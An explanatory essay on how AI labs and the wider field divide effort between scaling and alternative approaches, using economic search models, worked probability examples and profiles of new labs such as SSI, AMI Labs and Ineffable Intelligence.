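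Parallel bets also have drawbacks besides the expense. MatthewBall.co's essay points out that each project receives less than it would under a focused strategy, and that staff get mixed signals about which one matters. Few teams enjoy competing with colleagues, and teams particularly dislike seeing their employer fund an outside rival. By the end of 2022, Microsoft had more than 1,500 in-house AI researchers and had also invested roughly $3 billion in OpenAI, whose team of about 250 had overtaken them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked, "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?"

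This parallel bet paid off for Microsoft's shareholders, because the company owned a stake in the project that pulled ahead of its internal one. Investing in another company also avoids part of the problem of splitting a lab, because the second approach gets its own staff and leaders who are focused only on it. Alphabet has done something similar with Discovery Loop, which its former chief scientist Jeff Dean left to co-found in August 2026. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power.

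### Start several, then choose

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson explained why it can make sense to start several projects and then narrow them down. He considered an organisation with several possible designs for something it wants to develop, such as an aircraft. Its first estimates of cost and performance are poor but improve as engineers work on the designs, and the early work is much cheaper than the late work. The organisation should therefore take several designs through the early stage and choose between them once it has learned enough to compare them.

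Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation is choosing how many equally promising designs to run. Each is expected to cost about $1 billion to finish, but the true costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $200 million, and the organisation learns a design's true cost only after spending $40 million on it. With two designs, the cheaper one will on average cost $113 million less than the expected $1 billion, so the second design is well worth the $40 million. A third lowers the expected cost by a further $56 million. A fourth lowers it by only $37 million, less than the $40 million needed to investigate it, so the organisation should run three.

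If the early estimates were twice as precise, with a standard deviation of $100 million, a second design would save $56 million and a third would save only $28 million more, so two would be enough. Parallel development is worth more when people know less at the start, provided they can learn cheaply.

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of one organisation pursuing several approaches at once. In 1942 its leaders did not know the best way to produce material for an atomic bomb, so they worked on several methods of enriching uranium and also on producing plutonium. They dropped one enrichment method, the centrifuge, that same year. Three others began as rivals but eventually ran in sequence, with each plant passing partly enriched uranium to the next. Few organisations have had a comparable budget or deadline.

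AI labs meet most of Nelson's conditions. Small experiments cost little compared with a large training run, and nobody knows which approach will lead to AGI. It is doubtful, however, whether small experiments teach a lab enough about which approaches are worth pursuing. They are very informative if Sutskever is right that demonstrating an idea takes few chips. If GPT-1 is the more typical case, a lab that compares ideas at small scale will discard good ones.

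AI that helps with research could change how many approaches a lab should run. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's progress. Anthropic treats the same idea as a reason to concentrate on its main model. But if AI agents also make it cheaper to test unfamiliar ideas, a lab should test more of them. If the cost of investigating a design in the example above fell from $40 million to $30 million, the fourth design would become worth running too.

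Nelson's argument supports starting with several approaches and then choosing among them, rather than keeping a permanent fifty-fifty split. Choosing means closing projects that people have worked on for years. Google made one such choice in 2023, when it merged Google Brain and DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis said in *Google DeepMind* that the merger would accelerate progress. Both labs had been training large transformers, so keeping them apart had given Google two attempts at one approach and little protection if that approach failed.

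### What splitting the budget costs

A hypothetical lab can choose between two approaches to AGI. Approach A has a 0.6 probability of being viable, meaning that it can lead to AGI at all. Approach B has a 0.3 probability of being viable, independently of A. If the lab puts its whole budget into a viable approach, it succeeds with probability 0.9. If it focuses on A, its probability of success is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

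Now suppose the lab splits its budget equally, and that a viable approach succeeds with probability 0.85 on half the budget. Then A succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, and B with probability 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. Both fail with probability 0.49 × 0.745, or about 0.365, so at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.635. Splitting the budget raises the lab's chance of success by almost ten percentage points, even though the lab considers B only half as likely as A to be viable.

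The gain disappears if half a budget does much less than a whole one:

| Chance that a viable approach succeeds on half the budget | Focus on A | Split, A and B independent | Split, B viable only if A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.635 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

When the approaches are independent, the break-even point is almost exactly 0.70. Half the budget must deliver about 77% of the chance of success that the full budget would. On the scaling curve for transformers, halving the compute raises the loss by only 3.5%, but half the budget could easily deliver less than 77% of the chance if success depends on crossing a threshold or on finishing before a rival with twice the compute.

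The last column assumes that B can be viable only when A is, so B mostly succeeds in cases where A would have succeeded anyway. Splitting gives at most 0.55 in the table, barely more than focusing, and the break-even point rises to about 0.83. Two approaches can fail together because they rely on the same kind of data or the same underlying model. If language models turn out to be a dead end, for instance, a robot controller built on Gemini may well be one too.

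A lab can do better than a fixed split by following Nelson's advice. Suppose that small tests can reveal which approaches are viable. At least one is viable with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. If the lab then commits fully to a viable one, it succeeds with probability 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.65. Even if the tests take enough time and money to lower the main project's chance from 0.9 to 0.8, the total is 0.58, which still beats focusing on A from the start. This holds even in the table's bottom row, where splitting the budget throughout works very badly.

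These tests would be worthless if B were viable only when A was, because the lab could then have gone straight to A. A company that wants protection from failure should therefore ask how different its second approach really is before deciding how much to spend on it.

Hassabis expects AGI to need both scaling and new ideas, so he is not mainly treating innovation as insurance against scaling's failure. If A and B are both necessary, a lab that pursues only A cannot succeed. An equal split in the most favourable row gives a probability of 0.51 × 0.255, or about 0.13, that both succeed.

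Even if AGI requires both scaling and new ideas, a lab doesn't have to supply both itself. It could concentrate on scaling and adopt the missing idea when another lab publishes it, much as OpenAI did with the transformer. This works less well if labs keep their best ideas secret, or if adapting a large model to a new idea takes years. Hassabis's case for pursuing both in one lab depends on those practical difficulties as much as on his view of what AGI requires.

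### Which idea to try first

Labs can also try approaches one after another. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman found the best order for investigating options when a searcher pays to learn what each one is worth and keeps only the best.

In the simplest case, an option costs c to investigate and yields a prize R with probability p, and otherwise nothing. Weitzman's rule gives each option an index

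z = R − c/p

The searcher tries options in descending order of index and stops on finding a prize worth more than the index of every remaining option. An option's index is the size of the sure prize, z, that would make trying it no longer worthwhile. If the option costs c to try and yields a prize R with probability p, someone who already holds z has an expected gain of p(R − z) from trying it. The index is the value of z at which that gain equals c.

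Suppose a lab is considering two research projects. Project A has a prize of 100, a 0.6 chance of success and a cost of 30. Project B has a prize of 300, a 0.1 chance of success and a cost of 10. On its own, A is worth 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30, and B is worth 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20. The lab should still try B first because B has the higher index, which is the prize minus the ratio of cost to chance of success. B's index is 300 − 10/0.1 = 200, and A's is 100 − 30/0.6 = 50.

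Starting with B is better because its success would make A unnecessary. A lab that starts with A will want to try B whether or not A succeeds, because even after gaining 100 from A, a 10% chance of gaining another 200 is worth 20 and costs only 10. It therefore always pays for both projects, and its expected net gain is 44. A lab that starts with B has a 10% chance of gaining 300, in which case it can skip A and save 30. That saving is worth 3 on average, so its expected net gain is 47.

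Weitzman's rule favours cheap tests of ideas that would be extremely valuable if they worked, even when they probably won't. It doesn't justify spending half a lab's budget on them. B comes first largely because it costs 10. If it cost 25, its expected net value would be only 5, and its index would fall to 50, tying with A's. If it cost more than 30, it wouldn't be worth trying.

### Guesses and rivals

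All these calculations depend on probabilities that nobody knows. In Weitzman's example, B should come first if its chance of success is 10%. At 4%, the two projects have the same index, and at 3%, B costs more than it is worth. A research director can probably tell a promising idea from a hopeless one, but no one can reliably tell a 10% chance of a breakthrough from a 3% chance.

Experts can misjudge even well-known labs over a few months. 财联社 reports that in August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis declared Gemini finished and put Google DeepMind's chance of ever regaining the state of the art at zero. By the end of November, Google had released four new versions of Gemini in about 50 days, and its researchers were asking SemiAnalysis to retract the statement. Forecasts about an untested method should be even less accurate, since this one concerned a familiar method at a lab with enormous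 resources.

Bad estimates are a reasonable argument for funding several approaches up to a point, but the same argument can justify funding almost anything. The worked model is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Two directors might both give B a 30% chance of being viable and still want different budgets, because one thinks half a budget is nearly as good as a whole one and the other thinks it is nearly useless. Experiments can at least provide some evidence about how much half a budget would achieve.

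Rivals can change which project a lab should try first. In the example above, a lab loses nothing by waiting to try its second project. Weitzman's full model discounts prizes that arrive later, but it doesn't include competitors. Suppose that while the lab works on its first project, a rival has some chance of taking every prize the lab hasn't yet claimed. Starting with B would then risk losing A's more dependable prize. If the lab can run only one project at a time, it should start with A once the rival's chance exceeds about 23%.

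A lab that can afford to run both approaches at full strength should do so even when the rival's chance is much lower. Running both gives an expected net gain of 44 and leaves nothing for the rival to take in the meantime, so it beats starting with B once the rival's chance exceeds about 11%. A race can therefore be a reason to run several approaches at once, even though labs more often cite it as a reason to concentrate.

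Few labs can afford to run several approaches at the scale of a frontier model. Alphabet looks like the best candidate. 财联社 reports that it planned to spend as much as $205 billion on AI in 2026, a plan that alarmed investors enough to wipe almost $500 billion off its market value in a day. Yet even there, 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), drawing on Reuters, describes friction between Google's cloud business and Google DeepMind over a limited supply of the company's own processors. Those chips also have to serve paying customers, so a speculative research project at Google competes for them with those customers as well as with Gemini.

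## The case for founding a lab on a different approach

A new lab that wants to build AGI starts with far less money than the leading labs. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded in Paris after leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). OpenAI committed about fifty times as much to compute for that year alone. On Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curve, a lab with a fiftieth of its rival's compute trains a model with about 22% higher loss.

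If a newcomer has a fiftieth of its rival's compute, but its method needs only a hundredth as much compute to get the same results, it is in the same position as a lab with twice its rival's compute. Founders of such labs reason roughly that they can't outspend the leaders on the leaders' own method, so their best chance is a method the leaders neglect.

Sutskever thinks there is plenty of room for labs that take a different approach. He told Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone started doing the same thing and there are now "more companies than ideas". He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and says the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers". He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything.

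A method may be neglected because it is bad. Large labs rarely publish their failures, so an outsider can't easily tell an unexplored idea from one that others have tried and abandoned. People who have worked inside those labs know more about what has been tried, and they started many of the neolabs. Radical Ventures counted more than 40 neolab founders from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined.

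### One winner can pay for the rest

An investor can back a lab like this while expecting it to fail. AMI's first round valued the company at about $4.5 billion, including the new money. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, attributes valuations on the scale of a trillion dollars to OpenAI and Anthropic. If AMI grew to be worth a trillion dollars and later funding rounds halved the first investors' share, they would get back about 110 times their money. They would therefore break even on average with just under a 1% chance of this outcome.

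A higher valuation raises the chance of success an investor needs. Sutskever's lab, SSI, was last publicly valued at $32 billion. Someone who invested at that price would get back only about 16 times their money in the same scenario, so they would need about a 6% chance of success to break even. Both calculations leave out middling outcomes and the years of waiting, but they show why a large valuation is poor evidence that a method works, since an investor would willingly back AMI while giving it only a 2% chance.

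Founders can't divide their work among forty labs, but many have something to fall back on if their lab fails. In Radical Ventures' middle scenario, a larger company absorbs a lab's staff and ideas, although the firm warns that the number of possible buyers is shrinking. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025. SSI refused, but its co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta.

Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion in funding, most of it raised within a single year. Labs that aim at general intelligence account for only $15 billion of this, against nearly $400 billion for the frontier labs. Other counts differ because people define neolabs differently. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) compares just six, and uses the word for billion-dollar start-ups whose founders came from the big labs. Radical Ventures has an obvious interest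 in the boom continuing, since it has invested in several of the companies it describes, including World Labs and Decart, and ends its article by inviting founders to get in touch.

Even a single lab's total can be hard to establish. FutureSearch counts $8 billion for SSI, from rounds of $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion, and Sutskever's figure of $3 billion dates from before the Nvidia deal. The companies called Nvidia's investment "substantial" in their announcement but didn't give an amount. Including the Nvidia money makes a big difference, since $8 billion would be more than half of Radical Ventures' $15 billion.

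Some investors also have reasons to fund these labs that have little to do with the science. Nvidia is the labs' most active strategic investor, and compute typically makes up well over half of their spending, so part of Nvidia's money comes back as chip orders. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) that Alphabet had invested in SSI too. Its stake works much as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI did.

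### How far behind a small lab is

Sutskever argues that SSI trails its rivals by much less in research compute than in funding. The rivals had raised far more by late 2025, but he told Patel that much of that money was earmarked for inference, which means running finished models for customers. He said "the difference becomes a lot smaller" once that is subtracted, along with spending on engineers, salespeople and the researchers who work on product features.

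Patel replied that public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments, excluding inference, at $5–6 billion a year. If SSI had spread its $3 billion over three years and spent all of it on compute, it would have had $1 billion a year, perhaps a fifth or a sixth as much. Sutskever's argument could still hold if large labs fragment their research compute, as he says. If OpenAI divided its experiments equally among six lines of research, SSI could match its spending on any one of them. But OpenAI can also combine two lines when one looks promising, which SSI can't do because it has only one.

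Both labs have grown since then. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its investment and access to its new Vera Rubin systems would let SSI increase its compute "by an order of magnitude". OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in 2026, so SSI's increase closes some of the gap. SSI is still a small lab, though, and all the money it has ever raised equals about a sixth of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

### Sutskever and generalisation

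The four best-known founders each think the leading labs are making a different mistake. Sutskever's objection is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Models need far more examples than a person does to learn a skill, and what they learn transfers less well to new situations.

Sutskever compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every proof technique. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said labs produce the first kind of student because they collect every contest problem they can find, generate more, and train the models on them all. He suspects that researchers also choose RL tasks that resemble the published benchmarks, which would make the models look more capable than they are.

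One reply, from Amodei, is that evolution has already done much of this learning for humans. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But he doesn't think it can explain how people learn mathematics or programming, which are far too recent. He argues that if people are good at learning those too, they probably just have a better learning algorithm.

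He suggested to Patel that a value function, which estimates how well things are going before a task is finished, may be part of what is missing. In the simplest form of RL, a model may take thousands of steps towards a solution and learn nothing until someone grades the result. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows that something went wrong without finishing the game. A model with a good value function could give up on a bad line of reasoning after a thousand steps and learn not to start it next time.

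But he says this would only make RL faster, and that a model can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. He says he has opinions about the deeper principle but can't discuss them because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", so outsiders can assess his diagnosis but not his remedy. He also acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make the problem harder.

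Sutskever's picture of the finished system also differs from OpenAI's definition of AGI. He imagines something like a very able 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it. Copies could learn different jobs at the same time and pool what they learned, which people can't do.

### The model expected in August

SSI's founders promised in 2024 that there would be "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). In the summer of 2026, Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the lab planned to release its first model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, wrote that he had just been given access to a new model that would be the year's most important release. He did not name it, but 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report, said that people quickly concluded it was Sutskever's.

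A day later Globes reported that the launch was expected by early the following week. It also cited unnamed experts who speculated that the model updated its own weights while reading a document.

SSI did not release the model. FutureSearch found that by 25 November, 29 months after its founding, the lab had published no model, product or paper, and put the chance of a release before the end of the year at 3%. SSI itself had never announced an August launch, so the episode is better evidence about its investors than about its research.

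SSI set out to say nothing publicly about its work, so its silence isn't a sign of failure. But the only evidence for its approach is Sutskever's record and the judgement of people who have seen the research. Nvidia invested after getting what the announcement calls "rare access" to the research, and presumably wouldn't have done so if the work had looked hopeless, though it may also have invested because it sells SSI chips.

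Sutskever has become less attached to secrecy. He told Patel that he now puts more weight on releasing AI incrementally, because people find it very hard to imagine powerful systems they haven't seen. He also said SSI might drop its plan to go straight to superintelligence if that turned out to take a long time.

### LeCun and prediction without pixels

LeCun objects to the data that language models learn from. In a lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), he said that these models "fool us into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language" but are "completely helpless" in the physical world. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he regards them as a dead end. He wants to build world models trained on video and other sensor data.

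Most of a video frame is unpredictable, which is a problem for training a model to predict the next frame the way language models predict text. If a car drives past a tree on a windy day, a model that predicts pixels has to guess where each leaf will be, and it uses much of its capacity on the leaves when only the car matters. AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) makes this argument for ignoring unpredictable details.

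LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next frame. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, builds one from scratch. An encoder, f, turns what the model can see, x, into a list of numbers called a representation. A second encoder, f′, does the same for the part that the model has to predict, y. A predictor, g, then tries to get from one representation to the other, and training makes the error small:

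error = ‖ g(f(x), a) − f′(y) ‖²

Here *a* is an action, such as moving a robot's arm, and is included in versions of JEPA used for planning. Because the error is measured between representations, the encoders can leave out the leaves.

The encoders can also leave out everything by turning every image into the same list of numbers. The predictor is then always right, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it. Early versions made the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first. Newer ones add a penalty unless the representations spread out in a multidimensional bell curve, which prevents them from all being the same.

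A robot with such a model can plan by encoding a picture of the goal, trying out many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picking the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. Planning with representations takes much less computation than generating video. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds to plan an action, compared with about 4 minutes for planning with generated pixels. That is still far too slow for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling cup.

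Litman points out that the argument for JEPA doesn't carry over to text, because words are already a compressed description of the world, with no irrelevant detail to ignore. So LeCun's bet is narrower than it first sounds. If JEPA works as intended, it will be better than language models at handling objects, but there is no particular reason to expect it to write better contracts. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* (2026) reports that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models complementary to language models. If AGI is defined to cover only work on a computer, AMI may hardly be competing to build it.

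### What AMI has shown

AMI has published research but has not released a product. FutureSearch (2026) found that as of late November AMI offered no hosted model and no way for developers to use one. Its leaders' forecasts have changed. In January LeBrun expected the first usable results in about a year, in April a press report suggested that a saleable product might take five, and in October LeCun said the first product was coming "soon". FutureSearch's median estimate is March 2028, though its AMI forecaster admits to believing in language models.

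The research is more encouraging. *H-JEPA* (2026), which FutureSearch attributes to researchers affiliated with AMI, stacks several world models. The lowest predicts the next moment in detail, and each level above it predicts further ahead and more abstractly, so a robot could first plan to reach the kitchen and then work out the steps. Planning this way beat planning at a single level and used a fraction of the compute during planning.

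Other JEPA work shows progress, but tasks with many steps remain difficult. Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained a single model to predict what will happen and to propose actions. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks that involve contact with objects, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on tasks with many steps, compared with 10.9%. One likely difficulty with hierarchical planning, according to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), is that a mistake in a high-level goal spreads to all the levels below it.

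These comparisons are with other world models. Nobody has yet shown a JEPA beating a leading language model on a test that both sides accept, and FutureSearch gives AMI a 21% chance of doing so before 2028.

Others are building world models with the methods LeCun rejects. In September 2026, World Labs, founded by the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, opened early access to a model that generates images, video and 3D scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes this model as a transformer whose performance improves with more training compute. If that trend continues, LeCun could be wrong about how to build world models even if he is right that AI needs them.

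### Silver and learning from experience

David Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind and later founded Ineffable Intelligence, a British lab that has raised more than a billion dollars. He set out his thesis with Richard Sutton in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a system that learns mainly from human writing will run out of useful data and struggle to go beyond what people already know, so it should learn mostly from the results of its own actions.

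Silver and Sutton want agents that run for months or years, instead of answering one question and starting over. Such an agent would act on the world directly and learn from measurable consequences. For example, a health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice. The user would still set the goal. If someone asked to get fitter, a second network would turn that request into a combination of measurements to improve, and would change the combination if the user was unhappy with the results.

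Evidence for this predates Ineffable. The first AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself, and won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated around 100 million more by attempting proofs and having a program check them.

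Go and formal proofs suit this method unusually well, though. A computer can play millions of games of Go overnight and reliably determine who won each one. A health assistant's advice can take weeks to show results, and the assistant can't test a thousand diets on the same person. Radical Ventures describes labs of this type as relying on accurate simulators, so the problem becomes how to build a simulator of whatever the agent is supposed to learn.

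Radical Ventures also summarises these labs' thinking as the view that language models only recombine human knowledge and cannot discover anything. That claim was already too strong in 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, found a way to multiply certain small matrices in fewer steps than anyone had before. But AlphaEvolve worked by proposing programs and having a computer score them, so it learned from results much as Silver recommends. The leading labs have also put a lot of compute into RL. Silver's position is still distinctive in how much learning he thinks should come from experience, but a lab built on Gemini or GPT could shift much further towards learning from experience without starting again.

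### Core Automation and Flapping Airplanes

Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before leaving to do research he thought was hard to do there. His lab, Core Automation, is looking for new learning algorithms and architectures, so it questions more of the standard recipe than Silver does. Radical Ventures groups Core Automation with the labs working on continual learning.

Today's models stop learning when training ends. A model can use a document that a user pastes into a conversation, but only for that conversation, because its weights stay the same. The natural fix would be to keep training after release, but this can damage what the model has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because neural networks store everything in the same weights. Training adjusts those weights to reduce errors, and an adjustment that helps with a customer's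 new accounting system may make the model worse at French grammar.

A lab can reduce forgetting by mixing old data in with the new, which is expensive, or by holding the most important weights nearly still, which leaves less room to learn. An algorithm that could add knowledge from a continuous stream without these drawbacks would be very valuable, but it would also make models harder to serve. A company can now serve millions of people from identical copies of one model, and it couldn't do so if each customer's model had learned different things. Giving Gemini a personal filing system, as Vinyals prefers, avoids both the forgetting and the serving problem. If filing systems turn out to be good enough, customers won't need Core Automation's algorithm, even if it works.

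Flapping Airplanes wants to train models on far less data. Sutskever has a similar concern, that people need fewer examples than models do. Learning from less data matters most in fields such as robotics, where there is no equivalent of the internet to learn from. Progress should be fairly easy to recognise, since the lab could train its model and a standard transformer on the same small dataset and compare them. For Core Automation, a convincing result would be a model that learned a long series of new tasks after release and still did well on the old ones.

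Both labs, like Ineffable, are much younger than SSI, so outsiders have less reason to expect finished systems from them by now.

### If the leaders copy it

If one of these labs succeeds, the leading labs could read its paper, hire a few of its researchers and run the method with fifty times the compute. By Sutskever's own reasoning, compute would then be one of the big differentiators again, so a new lab has an advantage only while the leading labs are still working on something else.

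There is a precedent in products as well as research. Radical Ventures cites the coding start-ups Magic and Poolside, which the large labs overtook with Codex and Claude Code.

SSI protects itself by keeping its ideas secret, whereas LeCun plans to make AMI's technology open source because he thinks AI is too powerful for any one company to control. *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI* also quotes him saying he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", partly because other companies would share the cost. If those companies help pay for the research and can use the results, AMI intends for them to copy its work.

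Secrecy probably protects a lab's lead for months or a few years, since researchers change jobs and rivals can work out where to look just from knowing that something works. That lead could still be valuable if the lab used it to raise money and get a working system to customers first. Investors might do well even if the lab lost the race, provided that a larger company bought it early enough. And anyone who simply wants AGI to be built has little reason to mind if Google uses the lab's idea to build it.

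The founders have a harder time answering the objection that the large labs are already working on all this. All four are pursuing ideas that the large labs know about. Hassabis names continual learning, memory and planning among the likely missing pieces. Google has its Genie world models, Nvidia has its Cosmos family, and JEPA came out of LeCun's group at Meta.

The founders would say that a lab can work on an idea without giving it enough compute. In the earlier example of five labs, spending 20 units of compute on an approach that needed 60 showed nothing. The founders' case therefore depends on their idea needing more compute than a side project gets at Google and less than a neolab can buy. Google will find the idea first if it needs only 5 units, and AMI will run out of money if it needs 500.

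### From a small demonstration to a large one

Patel asked Sutskever how SSI, without the frontier labs' compute, would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer and which were brittle. Sutskever replied that a lab doing something different doesn't need the largest possible scale to prove its approach, and that SSI had enough compute "to convince ourselves and anyone else".

There is a specific way in which this could go wrong. Suppose a lab tests a new method at small scale and gets a loss 15% lower than a transformer's, but the new method improves more slowly as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.03 instead of 0.05. If C is the multiple of the compute used in the first test, the ratio of the new method's loss to the transformer's is

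0.85 × C^0.02

The new method performs better until C reaches about 3,400, and worse from then on. Frontier training runs can easily be more than 3,400 times the size of a small lab's first experiments, so the lab's researchers could report their results honestly and still wrongly conclude that their method would be better at frontier scale.

A careful lab can guard against this by testing at several sizes. In the example, ten times the compute would cut the new method's lead from 15% to 11%, and a hundred times would cut it to about 7%, so the lab would see the trend well before the method fell behind. A method could also look worse than a transformer in small tests but improve faster with more compute, and a lab that ran only small tests would throw away the better idea.

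When SSI announced the Nvidia deal, Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". With the new hardware, SSI should be able to test that research at about ten times the scale it could reach before. That is enough to detect whether the method's lead shrinks quickly with scale, but it may not be enough to show how the method compares at the size of GPT-6 Astra.

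## The case for keeping the whole field diverse

Each lab has some reason to leave unusual approaches to others, because much of the benefit of trying one goes to people who didn't pay for it. If AMI's world models fail, for example, its investors lose about a billion dollars, while every other lab learns something useful for free. Larger labs can also copy the models if they work, as AMI intends.

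People who want to keep the whole field diverse argue that it can end up with too few approaches even when every lab makes a sensible choice for itself. They want funders and governments to support approaches that labs neglect, or they want to change how science rewards researchers.

### Ten groups and two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can work it out from X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives any one chemist a better chance, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

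The mistake is easier to see with numbers, which are invented here. Ten research groups can choose between approaches A and B. Kitcher used a return function for the probability that a method succeeds when n groups work on it, and the simpler of his two versions is

p(n) = P × (1 − e^(−kn))

P is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and k sets how quickly extra groups help. In this example, P is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and k is 0.5 for both. As in Kitcher's model, A and B never both succeed, so the chance that one of them succeeds is the sum of their separate chances.

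| Groups on A | Groups on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.596 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.815 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.826 |

A single group has a 24% chance of finding the answer with A and a 12% chance with B, so a group that considers only its own chance chooses A. But once nine groups are working on A, a tenth would raise the field's chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point by joining them, compared with almost 12 points by working on B.

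In a field of N groups, the best number to put on A is

n = (kN + ln P_A − ln P_B) / 2k

which comes to 5.7 here. The formula also gives conditions under which a field should concentrate. If k were below about 0.07, ten groups would make so little headway on either approach that all ten should work on A.

Kitcher then considered a neighbouring country whose chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, each group using it is equally likely to be the winner. With all ten groups on A, each has a 6.0% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to B nearly doubles its chance to 11.8%. A second and a third group also gain by switching. A fourth would get only 6.5% from B, compared with 8.3% if it stayed. The groups therefore settle at seven on A and three on B, which is close to the best possible split for the field even though each group wants only the prize.

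Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied similar reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Under this rule, nobody gains by joining a crowded project and finishing second. Strevens argued that the rule allocates researchers efficiently wherever a second success adds little to the first, even though it looks harsh on someone who was a week behind.

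Both models have critics. Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) objects that the argument assumes findings will replicate, while the priority rule discourages scientists from trying to replicate them. Michael Weisberg's research summary, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes his work with Ryan Muldoon, which criticises both models because small changes in their assumptions can overturn the results.

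The most doubtful assumption for AI labs is that those using a crowded method earn little. Anthropic earns billions of dollars a quarter while its rivals sell models built in much the same way. A lab that can earn that much without winning the race to AGI has little reason to switch to a less popular method, so shared credit probably does less to spread AI labs across methods than it did for Kitcher's chemists.

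### When one defector is too few

Kitcher's other return function rises slowly at first, then steeply once enough people are working on an approach, and then levels off. If an approach needs four of the ten groups to reach its full potential, this curve gives one group working on B a 4.7% chance of success, two groups 15%, three 25% and four 30%.

When every group pursues A, each again has a 6% chance of winning the prize. A group that switched alone would have only a 4.7% chance, so none switches, and the field's chance of success stays at 60% even though a split of six and four would raise it to 90%. If two groups switched together, each would have a 7.5% chance, and a third would then want to follow.

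Kitcher's remedy was "a certain amount of local autocracy", in which laboratory heads who change their minds can take their staff with them. Neolab founders do something similar. A lone researcher at Google who believes in continual learning may get nowhere, but one who raises a billion dollars and hires a team can start with enough people that each additional researcher substantially raises the chance of success.

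People who favour concentration argue that ideas need a great deal of compute before their value becomes clear. If they are right, an individual lab is wise to concentrate, but the same fact makes it easier for the whole field to get stuck on one approach.

### Slower news

Kitcher's groups know how promising each method is, but real researchers have to find out from experiments, including other people's, and one misleading result can persuade nearly everyone. In 1954 a doctor examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, and most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. He had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that bacteria were the main cause.

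The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this kind of mistake with simulations in 2007 and 2010, and *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains and extends his work. In one example, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that the new drug is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random opinion, gives the preferred drug 1,000 times, and updates that opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. Giving the old drug teaches them nothing about the new one, so if they all go back to the old drug, they get no more evidence and never correct the mistake.

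Zollman compared networks where every doctor sees all the results with rings where each doctor hears from only two neighbours. Doctors in the rings took longer to agree, but they chose the better drug more often. An unlucky batch of results reached only a few doctors in a ring, so the others went on using the new drug.

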